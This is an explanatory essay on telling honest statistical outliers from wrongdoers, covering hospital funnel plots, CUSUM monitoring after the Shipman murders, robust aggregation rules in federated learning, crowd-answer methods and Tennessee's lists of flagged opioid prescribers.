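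Spiegelhalter and colleagues also criticise HealthGrades, an American rating system that gave hospitals one or five stars if they fell outside the central 90% of results expected by chance. Chance alone would put 5% of hospitals in each group. HealthGrades reported 10% to 15% in each, which suggests that between a third and a half of the hospitals it singled out were flagged by chance.

One remedy is to set the limits by the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. This is another way of setting a target for precision, but here a flag counts as false only if chance produced it. A hospice doctor's high prescribing rate isn't due to chance, so her flag would count as a true discovery.

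### Doctors with few patients

Flags caused by luck are common in very small practices. Suppose a doctor has 10 patients, each with a 5% chance of needing high doses. The chance that none of them do is 59.9%, and the chance that exactly one does is 31.5%, which leaves an 8.6% chance that two or more do. Her rate would then be at least 20%, four times her true rate. Among 1,000 such doctors, about 86 would show a rate that high. With 50 patients, the probability of a rate of 20% or more falls to about one in 6,000.

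Luck can distort a baseline too. From 2004 the British government wanted hospital trusts to halve their MRSA infections by 2008, and it based each trust's yearly targets on its count in a single year. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe the case of the Taunton and Somerset trust, which had 37 cases in 2002–03 but only 23 in its baseline year. Over the next four years it had 40, 41, 38 and 17 cases, and missed its target in three of the four years. A lucky year had made its usual performance look like a deterioration. An average over several years would have been a fairer baseline.

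The regulator allowed for some chance variation when judging trusts against these targets. It counted a trust as underachieving only if its infections were more than one standard deviation above the target, and as failing at three. The lower threshold was still strict, since a trust whose true risk exactly matched its target would cross it about 16% of the time. The regulator set the lower threshold at two standard deviations where the standard was a national average or a trust seemed to have less scope to improve.

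### Funnel plots and overdispersion

A funnel plot sets wider limits for smaller practices. For a proportion such as the share of patients on high doses, they are approximately

*t* ± *k*√(*t*(1 − *t*) ÷ *n*)

where *t* is the expected share, *n* is the number of patients and *k* is usually 2 or 3. The square root is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. With an expected share of 5% and *k* = 3, the upper limit is 25.7% for a doctor with 10 patients, 11.5% for one with 100 and 7.1% for one with 1,000.

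The formula relies on the bell curve, which fits badly when numbers are very small. A doctor with three high-dose patients out of ten is over the 25.7% limit, and this happens by chance 1.2% of the time, many times more often than the limit should allow. Spiegelhalter and colleagues therefore recommend calculating such limits from the exact probability of each count.

Even exact limits are correct only if all honest doctors have the same underlying rate. In practice their rates differ, because their patients differ in ways that the records miss. Results therefore vary by more than chance can explain, which statisticians call overdispersion. It causes most trouble for large practices, where chance variation is small and the funnel is narrow. If honest doctors' true shares vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, about 16% of those with 1,000 patients would exceed the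 7.1% limit, whereas a three-standard-deviation limit should flag about one in a thousand.

One correction adds the real variation to the chance variation, so that the limits become

*t* ± *k*√(*t*(1 − *t*) ÷ *n* + τ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of honest doctors' true shares, here 2 points.

| Patients | Upper limit, chance only | Upper limit, with real variation added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.7% | 26.5% |
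| 100 | 11.5% | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 11.3% |

The corrected limit never falls below 11%, however many patients a doctor has. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study of David Spiegelhalter's research on such comparisons, describes a funnel that stops narrowing and tends towards parallel lines.

Correcting for overdispersion can change the results a great deal. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* applied funnel plots to heart-attack and related data from 41 hospitals. Several hospitals were outliers without the correction, but with it, one was an alert and one was better than expected. The estimated overdispersion factor was 4.39, which normally means the variance was more than four times what chance would produce.

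The extra variation may include bad care as well as differences between patients, and the formula cannot separate them. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'* found that systematic differences in mortality may remain among Dutch intensive care units inside the widened limits. It is therefore unsafe to assume, as is usual, that such units differ only by chance. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* recommends that analysts first look for the missing factor that explains why so many points lie outside the funnel, and use statistical correction only as a last resort.

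That seems the right order for a monitor of wrongdoing too. Wider limits help honest doctors who are somewhat unusual, but a hospice doctor with 40% of her patients on high doses is far outside either funnel, so she needs a better peer group or a case-mix adjustment. Wider limits also make it easier for a dishonest doctor at 10% to avoid being flagged.

### Monitoring death rates after Shipman

The murders by Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, led researchers to try these methods on a real case. A jury convicted him in 2000 of murdering 15 patients. A public inquiry later identified 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones, according to Spiegelhalter and Best in *Shipman's statistical legacy* (2004). Most were older women. He had practised for more than twenty years before the police arrested him in 1998, and nobody had been monitoring death rates by doctor.

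Frankel, Sterne and Davey Smith (2000), in *Mortality variations as a measure of general practitioner performance*, doubted that monitoring would have caught Shipman. With 99% limits on annual deaths, about 45 of England's roughly 9,000 general practices would cross the upper limit each year by chance alone. A practice with 3,600 patients, like Shipman's, could have 18 more deaths than average in a year without crossing it. That was more than the yearly average implied by even the high estimates of his killings at the time. They added that the real number of false flags would be higher, because death rates also depend on age, poverty and the presence of hospices or old people's homes.

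Their calculation treats each year separately, and a murderer who kills steadily leaves a trail over many years. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. In a simplified version designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations, let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which a doctor's deaths exceed the expected number in a given year. The chart then follows the rule

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 2*z* − 2)

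The quantity 2*z* − 2 measures how much better the year's deaths fit a raised death rate than a normal one. An average year lowers the running total, but never below zero. If the alarm line is at 3, a doctor who is 1.6 standard deviations above the norm for three years in a row sets off the alarm, because the total rises from 0 to 1.2, 2.4 and then 3.6. No single year would have crossed a line at two standard deviations. A lasting difference with an honest cause adds up in the same way.

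The Shipman Inquiry commissioned a team at Imperial College London to find out whether such charts could work in practice. Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003), in *Following Shipman*, used deaths from 1993 to 1999 among the patients of 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities, including Shipman's. Digital Health's *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work* (2003) explains that the team linked the national death register to doctors' patient lists by NHS number or, where that was missing, by other details. The team adjusted for age but had very little information about how ill the patients were. Spiegelhalter and Best report that death rates still varied more than thirtyfold between doctors after this adjustment. Aylin and colleagues therefore allowed for overdispersion, and they set alarm lines that accounted for testing so many doctors.

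When the chart was set to detect a rise of two standard deviations, 33 doctors, including Shipman, crossed its threshold. The abstract gives a 97% rate of successful detection and a 5% false-alarm rate. Both figures are for detecting raised death rates, not murderers. If Shipman was the only murderer among the 33, the chart's precision for detecting murderers was 1 in 33, or 3%.

A stricter version flagged 12 doctors, again including Shipman. Billett, Kendall and Old (2005), in *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*, explain that this chart looked for a rise of four standard deviations. The change removed 21 of the 32 apparently false flags, but precision was still only one in 12, or 8%. At the same rates, monitoring all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales for seven years would have flagged roughly 300 innocent doctors on the stricter setting and 860 on the looser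 one. These figures are rough because the five health authorities may not have been typical.

Aylin and colleagues thought that poor data and large numbers of patients in nursing homes or hospices probably explained most of the additional alarms. Spiegelhalter and Best report that, for the 11 other doctors on the stricter chart, a substantial share of deaths had occurred in care homes. Patients there are old and ill and often die, whoever their doctor is. A doctor who looks after a whole home has many such patients, and the study's only adjustment for their frailty was three broad age bands.

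Five of those 11 doctors worked in West Sussex, where Billett and colleagues investigated them. The excess remained after they used finer age bands and adjusted for sex. In the year each doctor crossed the threshold, deaths among that doctor's patients were 45% to 139% above the county average. Across the five, 37% of deaths occurred in nursing homes and private hospitals, compared with 22% in the county. Doctors with a higher share of deaths in these places also tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.95, although a correlation across five doctors is weak evidence by itself.

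Two experienced local doctors then read the notes of 153 dead patients and independently considered whether they would have signed each death certificate. For 114 patients, at least one of them would have. For the other 39, neither was sure. The patient's history pointed to the certified cause of death in only 23% of these cases, compared with 84% of the rest. This difference, which looked worrying at first, reflected incomplete notes. Some of the missing information was probably in the nursing homes' files or on the practices' computers. The investigators found no evidence of poor care.

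Their conclusion has some gaps. They studied only one year for each doctor, the reviewers knew which doctors were under investigation, and they had no comparison group of ordinary doctors. They also noted that care in nursing homes can be poor, so tracing a high death rate to the homes does not prove that the deaths were unavoidable. There were no routine records of how many nursing-home residents each doctor looked after, which a monitor would need to adjust the doctors' death rates. The work was slow and expensive, and it covered only five flags.

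Richard Baker, who had audited Shipman's practice for the government, replied in *Mortality rates in primary care* (2005). He thought that reading a sample of the notes would have been enough unless it raised concerns. He also thought the debate put too much weight on statistical technique, and pointed out that some of the inquiries he received about doctors had begun with concerns about their work other than their death rates. But he wanted routine monitoring, because without it practices with high death rates, whatever the cause, would remain undetected.

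It is uncertain how much earlier monitoring would have caught Shipman. Spiegelhalter and Best cite an analysis that put the first possible signal at the end of 1985, thirteen years before his arrest, but they call this only theoretical because the data did not exist at the time. According to an estimate in an evidence document published by the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later British public inquiry, the 1993–99 charts would have given a signal about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. A flag at either date would have saved lives only if someone had investigated it and ruled out the innocent explanations that fitted the other doctors.

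The same kind of chart was later used to monitor hospitals. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes an Imperial College system that has sent English hospital trusts monthly alerts since 2007, covering deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures. Soon after the system started, its alerts were critical in prompting an investigation that found severe failings in emergency care at Stafford Hospital.

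## Why deviation alone cannot tell an honest outlier from a dishonest one

Shipman and the doctors with many nursing-home patients crossed the same threshold on the same chart, so investigators needed facts from outside the chart to tell them apart. A better formula would not have been enough, as a small example shows.

Suppose ten participants each report a number, and someone wants the average of the honest reports. Nine participants report 0 and one reports 10. The right average is 0 if the tenth participant is lying and 1 if the tenth is honest. The ten numbers are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the numbers must give the same answer in both. An answer of 0 or 1 could be off by 1. An answer of 0.5 is off by 0.5 in either case, and no other answer has a smaller worst-case error.

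More generally, let a share *d* of the participants report *x* while everyone else reports 0. The right average is either 0 or *dx*, so any rule's estimate is off by at least *dx*/2 in one of the two cases. Adding participants doesn't reduce this error if the share stays the same. With 1,000 participants, 100 of whom report 10, the unavoidable error is still 0.5.

The argument assumes that an honest participant could be that far from the rest. If everyone knew that honest reports never exceed 3, a report of 10 would have to be false. Similarly, if someone knew that 90% of such reports were lies, answering 0 would usually be right, but neither fact can be learned from the ten numbers alone.

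The same reasoning applies to accusations. If a monitor measures only how far doctors are from their peers, it can't distinguish a hospice doctor from a doctor with the same figures who sells prescriptions, so it has to flag both or neither.

### Training one AI model on many people's data

Researchers have proved a version of this result for federated learning, a way to train one AI model on data that stays with many participants, such as phones or hospitals. The model contains a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts to reduce the model's errors on examples.

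*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes federated learning as three steps that repeat many times. A central server sends the current model to the participants. Each participant trains it further on its own data and sends back the resulting changes to the parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into one and applies it to the model. Google has used federated learning to predict the next word on its phone keyboard.

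The standard way to combine updates is to average them, giving more weight to participants with more examples. But a single faulty machine can skew a plain average as far as it likes, as *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) points out, and the server can't inspect the data behind an update. Researchers call participants that may send anything at all "Byzantine", after a puzzle about treacherous generals. They have proposed many protective rules to replace the average, and three are especially common:

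- The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and uses the middle value of the changes that participants propose.
- The trimmed mean also takes each parameter separately. It drops the *k* largest and *k* smallest values and averages the rest.
- Krum compares whole updates. With *n* participants, of whom at most *f* are malicious, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. It then uses only the update with the smallest total.

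With protection against one liar, all three rules give 0 on the ten numbers. The middle value is 0, and the trimmed mean drops the 10 and one of the 0s, then averages the remaining eight 0s. Krum picks a 0 because each 0 has a total of 0, while the 10 has a total of 700. All three rules are therefore right if the tenth participant is lying and wrong by 1 if it is honest.

An honest participant with rare data can lose its influence in the same way. Suppose only one hospital treats a certain disease. Only its updates push the model towards recognising the disease, so they look extreme on the relevant parameters. The median and the trimmed mean discard those values, while Krum picks another hospital's update. If this happens in every round, the model may never learn to recognise the disease.

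### A limit on every rule

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves a theorem about training by comparing two cases. In one, everyone is honest, but a share δ of the participants have unusual data. In the other, the same share are malicious and behave as if they had that data. The server receives the same updates in both cases, although the best model is different.

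The theorem measures error by the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the model's remaining error and is zero at the best model. If ζ² is an upper limit on the variance of honest participants' gradients, then in at least one of the two cases

squared gradient ≥ δζ²/4

The ten numbers are a special case in which the best value of one parameter is 0 for nine participants and 10 for the tenth. The proof sets ζ² to δ*x*², which here is 0.1 × 100 = 10, slightly above the actual variance of 9. The bound is then 0.1 × 10/4 = 0.25, the square of the 0.5 from the simple argument.

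The unavoidable error grows with the share of attackers and the variation among honest participants, and longer training does not remove it. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that good protective rules come within a constant factor of this minimum, so another rule using the same information could do little better.

Karimireddy and colleagues found one way around the limit. If a model is large enough to fit every honest participant's data at once, honest updates all shrink towards zero as training approaches the best model, which makes attacks easier to spot. They think this condition holds in most realistic training. The workaround doesn't help with monitoring doctors, though, because a hospice doctor's prescribing never converges with that of family doctors.

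Protection also has a price when nobody is attacking. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, studied rules that guard against *g* malicious participants when there are really *f*, with *g* at least as large as *f*. They proved that the worst-case squared error is at least

*g*/(*n* − *f* − *g*) × the variance among honest participants

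With ten honest participants and a rule that protects against one liar, the minimum squared error is a ninth of the variance. The ten numbers have a variance of 9, so the squared error is at least 1, which is the error from answering 0 when the right answer is 1. Protecting against three liars raises the fraction to three sevenths, but protecting against too few liars is more dangerous because the error can then be arbitrarily large.

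### What protection costs honest participants

Karimireddy and colleagues trained models to recognise handwritten digits, using 20 participants and no attackers. Some digits were much rarer than others. The protective rules worked well when all participants had similar data, but several did badly when different participants held different digits.

| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, varied data | Accuracy, varied data with bucketing |
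|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that accuracy below 90% here means the model has learned only the two or three most common digits.

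One remedy, bucketing, puts the updates into small random groups and averages each group before applying a protective rule such as the median. Suppose about half the participants report −1 and half report +1. The average is near 0, but the median is −1 or +1. If the server first averages random pairs, about half of the results are 0, so their median is usually 0.

Bucketing does much less for a lone outlier. Pairing the ten numbers gives four 0s and one 5, so the median is still 0. Two groups of five would give 0 and 2, whose median is 1, the same as the plain average, so a liar would have full influence again. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that pairs can double the share of malicious inputs, and that random grouping can't guarantee less variation in every round. Its method instead averages each update with its nearest neighbours, which gave smaller errors in its experiments. Set to protect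 against one liar, this method would turn the 10 into about 1.1 and leave the other numbers at 0, so the median would still be 0.

Centred clipping keeps distant updates but limits how far they can pull the result. If the reference point is 0 and the limit is 5, the server counts the 10 as a 5 and gets an average of 0.5. This is the best compromise for the ten numbers, but only because the limit happens to be right. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend clipping in practice and describe setting the limit automatically as an open problem. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that clipping can give biased results and fails when honest data vary greatly and many updates are outliers.

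Plain averaging sometimes works better than robust methods even under attack. Karimireddy and colleagues tested an attack that exploits differences between honest participants, with five malicious participants out of 25. When data varied between participants, plain averaging reached 93% accuracy, compared with 64% for the coordinate-wise median and 37% for Krum. Bucketing raised the median to 79% and Krum to 53%. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that if attackers can only mislabel their data and honest data differ enough, the error of plain averaging is of the lowest possible order.

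These experiments divided standard datasets artificially. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) used medical data with its real divisions between hospitals and regions. In a group of four hospitals with heart-disease data, the Swiss hospital had only 30 training patients and sent the most unusual updates. When every hospital was honest, the protective rules gave it 49% to 66% of the influence an equal share would have given it. In the other two datasets, the rules tended to discount larger institutions, whose updates were further from the rest, so small size was not the cause.

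The effect on accuracy varied by method and dataset. On skin images from six centres, with equal weights and no attacker, plain averaging scored 49.6%, centred clipping 49.4%, the median 44.3% and Krum 23.2%. On the heart data, the median scored 72.8% and plain averaging 70.9%, so discounting an outlier doesn't always make the overall result worse. Excluding a whole hospital can do much more harm. Leaving out either of the two largest hospitals in the heart data, with no attack, cut accuracy by 15 to 19 points under the median, the geometric median and clipping.

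### When fairness makes honest updates larger

Some federated systems deliberately give more weight to participants for whom the model works badly. In one common version, each participant multiplies its update by its loss, which measures the model's error on its data. A participant with a loss of 4 and an ordinary update of size 1 sends the same thing as one with a loss of 1 and an update of size 4. The server receives only the product, so a large update from a badly served participant can look the same as one from someone exaggerating.

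In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a screen that rejected updates by size. Across four datasets, it rejected 22% to 36% of the honest updates from the participants with the highest losses. It caught 61% to 69% of the malicious updates.

Their own method gives the server 20 trusted, correctly labelled examples of each class, such as each digit. The server uses these to work out what update each class would produce, then rejects updates that are implausibly large or don't look like any mixture of the classes. This removed 86% to nearly 100% of malicious updates and only 0% to 9.7% of the high-loss honest ones. The improvement came from the trusted examples, which let the server check an update's content as well as its size.

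On news articles, the screen completely missed one attack and, in the worst case, rejected 68% of high-loss honest updates. A malicious update also passes if it looks like a plausible mixture and has a plausible size. An attack of this kind cut accuracy on small photographs from 82.4% to 65.6%. Sun and colleagues also found that preparing for too many attackers reduced fairness more than accuracy, because the method used its spare rejections on honest participants.

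### Using a participant's history

To tell an honest outlier from a dishonest one, a monitor needs information that would differ between the two. Comparing the hospice doctor with doctors who do similar work provides some of this information. Researchers can sometimes look inside an AI model for the cause of an output. A participant's record over many rounds can also help.

Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, warn that Krum and the trimmed mean can exclude honest participants with unusual data. Their system gives each participant a reputation based on its performance, how anomalous its updates are and how it behaves over time. A suspicious participant at first loses some influence rather than being excluded, and it can recover its reputation later. This should help an honest participant that has had a bad connection or a few odd rounds.

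A reputation score may not help an honest participant whose data are always unusual, because anomaly is part of the score and the participant could lose influence in every round. A longer record of the same deviation also doesn't show who is honest, because a dishonest participant can report the same false value every time. This is why the limit that Karimireddy and colleagues proved does not shrink with longer training. A record is more useful if someone has checked parts of it. If a hospital has sent strange results 20 times and independent tests confirmed all of them, the next strange result deserves more trust.

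### Using a small trusted dataset

FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, gives the server a small dataset that its operators have collected and checked themselves. Fewer than 100 examples were enough in their tests. In each round, the server trains on this data to produce its own update, then gives every participant a trust score:

trust score = the larger of 0 and the cosine of the angle between the participant's update and the server's

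The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server also rescales every update to the length of its own update, so nobody gains influence by sending a large one. It then averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score.

Suppose the server's update changes two parameters by (3, 4). A participant that sends (4, 3) gets a score of 24/25, or 0.96. One that sends (40, 30) gets the same score and, after rescaling, has the same effect. One that sends (−4, 3) scores 0 and has no influence.

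Unlike the median, FLTrust can work when most participants are malicious. When Cao and colleagues made 60% of participants malicious and tailored the attack to FLTrust, its error rate on handwritten digits was 4%, the same as plain averaging without an attack. But in Sun and colleagues' later experiments on small photographs, FLTrust's accuracy fell to 44% under the worst of seven attacks, compared with 74% for their own method. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes another method with trusted data, which needs only an honest server and one honest participant.

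Cao and colleagues found that the trusted data must resemble the participants' data overall. The participant that sent (−4, 3) might be an attacker or an honest hospital whose rare cases are missing from the server's examples. An insurer would have the same problem if its trusted set of investigated doctors included no hospice doctors.

### Asking one more question

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to recover a correct answer that only a minority gives. The researchers asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, since both sides were about equally sure.

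The "surprisingly popular" rule requires respondents to also predict what share of people will say yes, then picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. When the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also realise that many others don't, so they expect to be in the minority. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore too high, and "no" gets more votes than predicted.

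Prelec and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two questions. One asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which it isn't, and the other asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In the model, each person's private evidence is like the toss of a biased coin. For Philadelphia, 20 out of 21 people would vote yes if it were the capital, and two out of three would if it were not. People know these odds but don't know whether Philadelphia is the capital, and they start out favouring yes by 7 to 5. After seeing their own evidence, yes voters expect 86% of people to vote yes and no voters expect 71%. Because Philadelphia isn't the capital, two thirds of people vote yes, so the average prediction is 81%. The calculation for Columbia is similar but starts from different odds.

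| In the model | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Here too, the votes and confidences are the same for both cities, so no rule that uses only those can be right about both. The predictions differ, and they point to the correct answer for each city.

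The rule also worked on real people, though not as well. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge.

The "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted, could help a panel that reviews flagged doctors. Suppose seven family doctors on the panel think a hospice doctor's prescribing is improper and expect 90% of the panel to agree. The other three members, palliative specialists, think it is proper but expect 80% to call it improper. On average, the panel predicts that 13% will vote "proper", but 30% do. The method therefore picks "proper", even though it lost the vote.

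The rule's theoretical guarantee assumes that respondents reason well about their own evidence and about how others would vote if each answer were true. The group must also be large enough to include informed people, and a panel of ten could easily reach the wrong answer by chance. The respondents' evidence must point to the truth, because the rule can only find the answer that best fits that evidence. If nobody on the panel knew anything about palliative care, the extra question would not help the hospice doctor.

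The rule also depends on respondents answering honestly. Prelec and colleagues note that someone could help a favoured answer by dishonestly predicting few votes for it. They suggest a scoring system that rewards truthful answers, but the reward may not be enough to keep someone honest who has a lot to gain from the verdict. The rule is therefore better suited to a panel of independent reviewers than to the people under suspicion.

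## Doctors flagged for unusual prescribing

Tennessee is one of the few places where anyone has published what happened to the people a monitor flagged. In 2018 the state's legislature ordered a study of prescribers whose opioid prescribing was "significantly statistically abnormal", and of what their licensing boards had done about them. The resulting study, *Opioid Prescribing Patterns and Prescriber Discipline in Tennessee* (Podesta, 2020), analysed prescriptions from 2017.

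The case that prompted the law involved a nurse in east Tennessee who had prescribed patients upwards of 51 pills a day. The state health department already knew about her and had opened inquiries between 2012 and 2015. Her hearing ended in February 2018, when the nursing board put her on probation and let her keep prescribing under some oversight. Better monitoring would not have changed that decision, but legislators also wanted to know how many others like her there were.

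### How Tennessee made its list

The data came from a state database that records the opioids and other controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. Podesta used five measures:

- the number and percentage of a prescriber's patients on opioids for more than 180 days
- the number and percentage on a high daily dose
- the number taking an opioid and a benzodiazepine (a class of sedatives that includes Valium) at the same time
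- the number with two overlapping opioid prescriptions
- the average daily dose of buprenorphine, an opioid used to treat addiction, per patient

The study gives two definitions of a high daily dose, the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine in one footnote and 117 in another.

Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants formed one peer group of 32,522 people, on the grounds that they practise similar forms of medicine. About 4,100 dentists formed another. Neither group was divided by specialty, so a hospice doctor's peers included dermatologists. For the first two measures, a prescriber normally had to be extreme in both number and percentage. This protects a busy doctor with a large, varied practice, and one with a tiny practice where three patients make up a large percentage. It does little to protect a hospice doctor with a full list, whose number and percentage are both high.

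The two measures of overlapping prescriptions used only numbers, because Podesta saw fewer good medical reasons for those combinations. But cancer patients, for example, often take a slow-release opioid all day and a fast-acting one when the pain breaks through.

The thresholds came from the quartile fence or, for skewed data, a variant that adds three times the distance between the median and the upper quartile to the upper quartile. On symmetrical data, the two methods give the same threshold. On the lognormal distribution used earlier, the variant would flag 5.7% of honest doctors and the ordinary fence 7.8%, so the variant only partly corrects for the skew.

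The threshold for overlapping opioid prescriptions was 79 patients, and 1,469 prescribers, or 4.5% of the peer group, exceeded it. A skewed distribution can produce about that many outliers without any wrongdoing. Because 1,469 was far too many to investigate, Podesta ran the outlier test again on that group alone, which raised the threshold to 545 patients and left 50 prescribers. That was still too many, so the study kept the top third, or 17.

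Repeating the test shortens the list, but it doesn't make the remaining people more likely to be guilty unless the most extreme prescribers are also the most dishonest. The final cutoff depended on how many files an analyst could read between the summer of 2019 and January 2020. This is a sensible way to ration work, but a larger staff would have produced a longer list, so "significantly statistically abnormal" had no fixed meaning.

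The study also used some judgement in borderline cases. It included one prescriber whose average buprenorphine dose of 24.26 milligrams was just under the threshold of 24.92, because that dose was well clear of everyone else's.

### What became of the 62

The final list had 62 names: 35 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants flagged for pain prescribing, three doctors flagged for addiction treatment, and 24 dentists. Podesta then looked up what the health department and the licensing boards had done about each of them since the start of 2017.

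| Outcome by November 2019 | Doctors | Nurse practitioners | Physician assistants | Dentists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disciplined | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Case being built | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Closed without discipline | 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| Never examined for prescribing | 10 | 2 | 2 | 17 | 31 |

The department had never opened an inquiry into the prescribing of 31 of the 49 people whose flags look false in this table, so nobody knew whether those 31 had done anything wrong. The table therefore does not show that 49 of the 62 flags were false.

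The 18 closed cases do not show that all 18 prescribers were innocent either. In 16 of them, a consultant from the same profession had decided not to seek discipline. Consultants considered the evidence, but they also tried to predict what the board would do, partly because a board that loses a case may have to pay the accused's legal fees. In six cases the evidence seemed too weak for a hearing, but the department still sent a private warning letter. Six of the 18 prescribers had also been in trouble before 2017. Some of the 18 were surely honest outliers, but the department discarded its full investigation files within 90 days of closing a case, so Podesta could not determine at what stage the consultants had closed the cases.

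Discipline is also an imperfect sign of guilt. One of the eight had been disciplined for something unrelated to prescribing. Of the other seven, four were on probation, two had given up their licences and one could not practise until a criminal case ended.

The list's precision was therefore at least 7 in 62, or 11%, if those seven findings were right, and it could have been much higher. Of the 26 people whose cases had ended, seven (27%) were disciplined over prescribing, but this rate can't be applied to the other 36. The department had learned of most of the disciplined prescribers through complaints, so the people it had examined were not a random sample of the list.

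A smaller exercise gives a clearer answer because the department investigated everyone it flagged. In 2017 it looked for dentists who prescribed unusual amounts of benzodiazepines and found six. The dental board disciplined three. The department found the other three dentists' prescribing appropriate, and two of them treated a high percentage of patients with jaw conditions, whose symptoms some benzodiazepines relieve. A precision of one half would be excellent for this kind of monitor, but six dentists are too few to establish that rate.

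The prescription totals could not have cleared the two dentists, so investigators had to find out who the dentists' patients were. Evidence of guilt also came from outside the database. When the boards disciplined people on the list of 62, their orders cited patients' charts and medical histories, never the prescribing data.

The study found a gap in the state's existing checks. The department had already opened an inquiry into everyone whom Podesta flagged for long-term prescribing or for high doses of buprenorphine, but it had missed about two thirds of those flagged for combining opioids with benzodiazepines. The state's older lists ranked prescribers by the amount of opioids they prescribed, which does not measure dangerous combinations. In the WPLN public radio story *Many Prolific Opioid Prescribers Have Gone Overlooked By Tennessee Regulators*, Podesta said the patterns might be explainable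 but were extraordinary enough to deserve a second look.

Seventeen of the 31 unexamined people were dentists, who were flagged if they had more than six patients on high doses, compared with about 400 for doctors. According to the study, many of the dentists' flags probably have a medical explanation. Separate peer groups made the comparison fairer, but a dentist could still be an outlier with a small number of high-dose patients.

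### The 2021 follow-up

The law also required the health department to identify statistical outliers every year. The Tennessee Department of Health's *Statistical Outliers Report* (2021) applied nearly the same method to 2019 data and produced a longer list of 142 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, plus 21 dentists.

Of the 142 people flagged, the department counted 17 who had received public discipline and 31 who had received a private letter of concern or warning. It calculated that 86% of the outliers with a complaint against them had received one or the other. That percentage is based on 56 people with a complaint, but elsewhere the same document puts the number at 85, which would make the share 56%. The count of 56 is described as covering complaints about prescribing, so the count of 85 may include complaints about other matters, but the document doesn't say so.

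Other figures are also inconsistent. The 17 disciplinary actions are listed as three revocations, one suspension, four probations and seven reprimands, which total 15. The number of outliers whose complaints were closed after a field investigation is given as 19 in one paragraph and 25 two paragraphs later. Some of the discipline concerned related matters, such as a prescriber's own impairment.

Even if the arithmetic were sound, the 86% would be a poor estimate of precision because it leaves out the 57 of the 142 people who had never been the subject of a complaint. The department explains that its investigations start from complaints. Of the 21 dentists, 15 had complaints against them, but none of those complaints concerned inappropriate prescribing.

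Complaints are not especially precise either. In 2024 the department reviewed 114 complaints of overprescribing, according to minutes of the Tennessee Controlled Substance Monitoring Database Committee (2025). It closed 62 because it found no violation and 25 for insufficient evidence, sent 12 letters of concern or warning, and referred 15 to the state's lawyers. These categories are more useful than "not disciplined" because they separate people who seem to have done nothing wrong from those the department couldn't prove anything against. A monitor's operators could record the outcomes of flags the same way.

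The University of Memphis's archive of the department's outlier reports lists only the 2021 edition. The legislature has since dropped the separate report but kept the duty to identify outliers. Under the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 2539* (2026), in force since July 2026, the health commissioner instead sends legislators one yearly summary that covers all the prescribers the state singles out, along with discipline and drug abuse.

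### A list based on patients' overdoses

Tennessee also has a list of "high-risk prescribers," whom a 2017 law requires the department to identify from clinical outcomes, including overdoses. The first list, in 2019, had ten names. Two of its five measures were fatal and nonfatal overdoses among patients who had an active opioid prescription from the prescriber. The department chose the other three by checking which measures had picked out prescribers the boards later disciplined. This should make the list better at predicting discipline, but it may also cause the list to keep missing a kind of wrongdoing that the boards have seldom punished.

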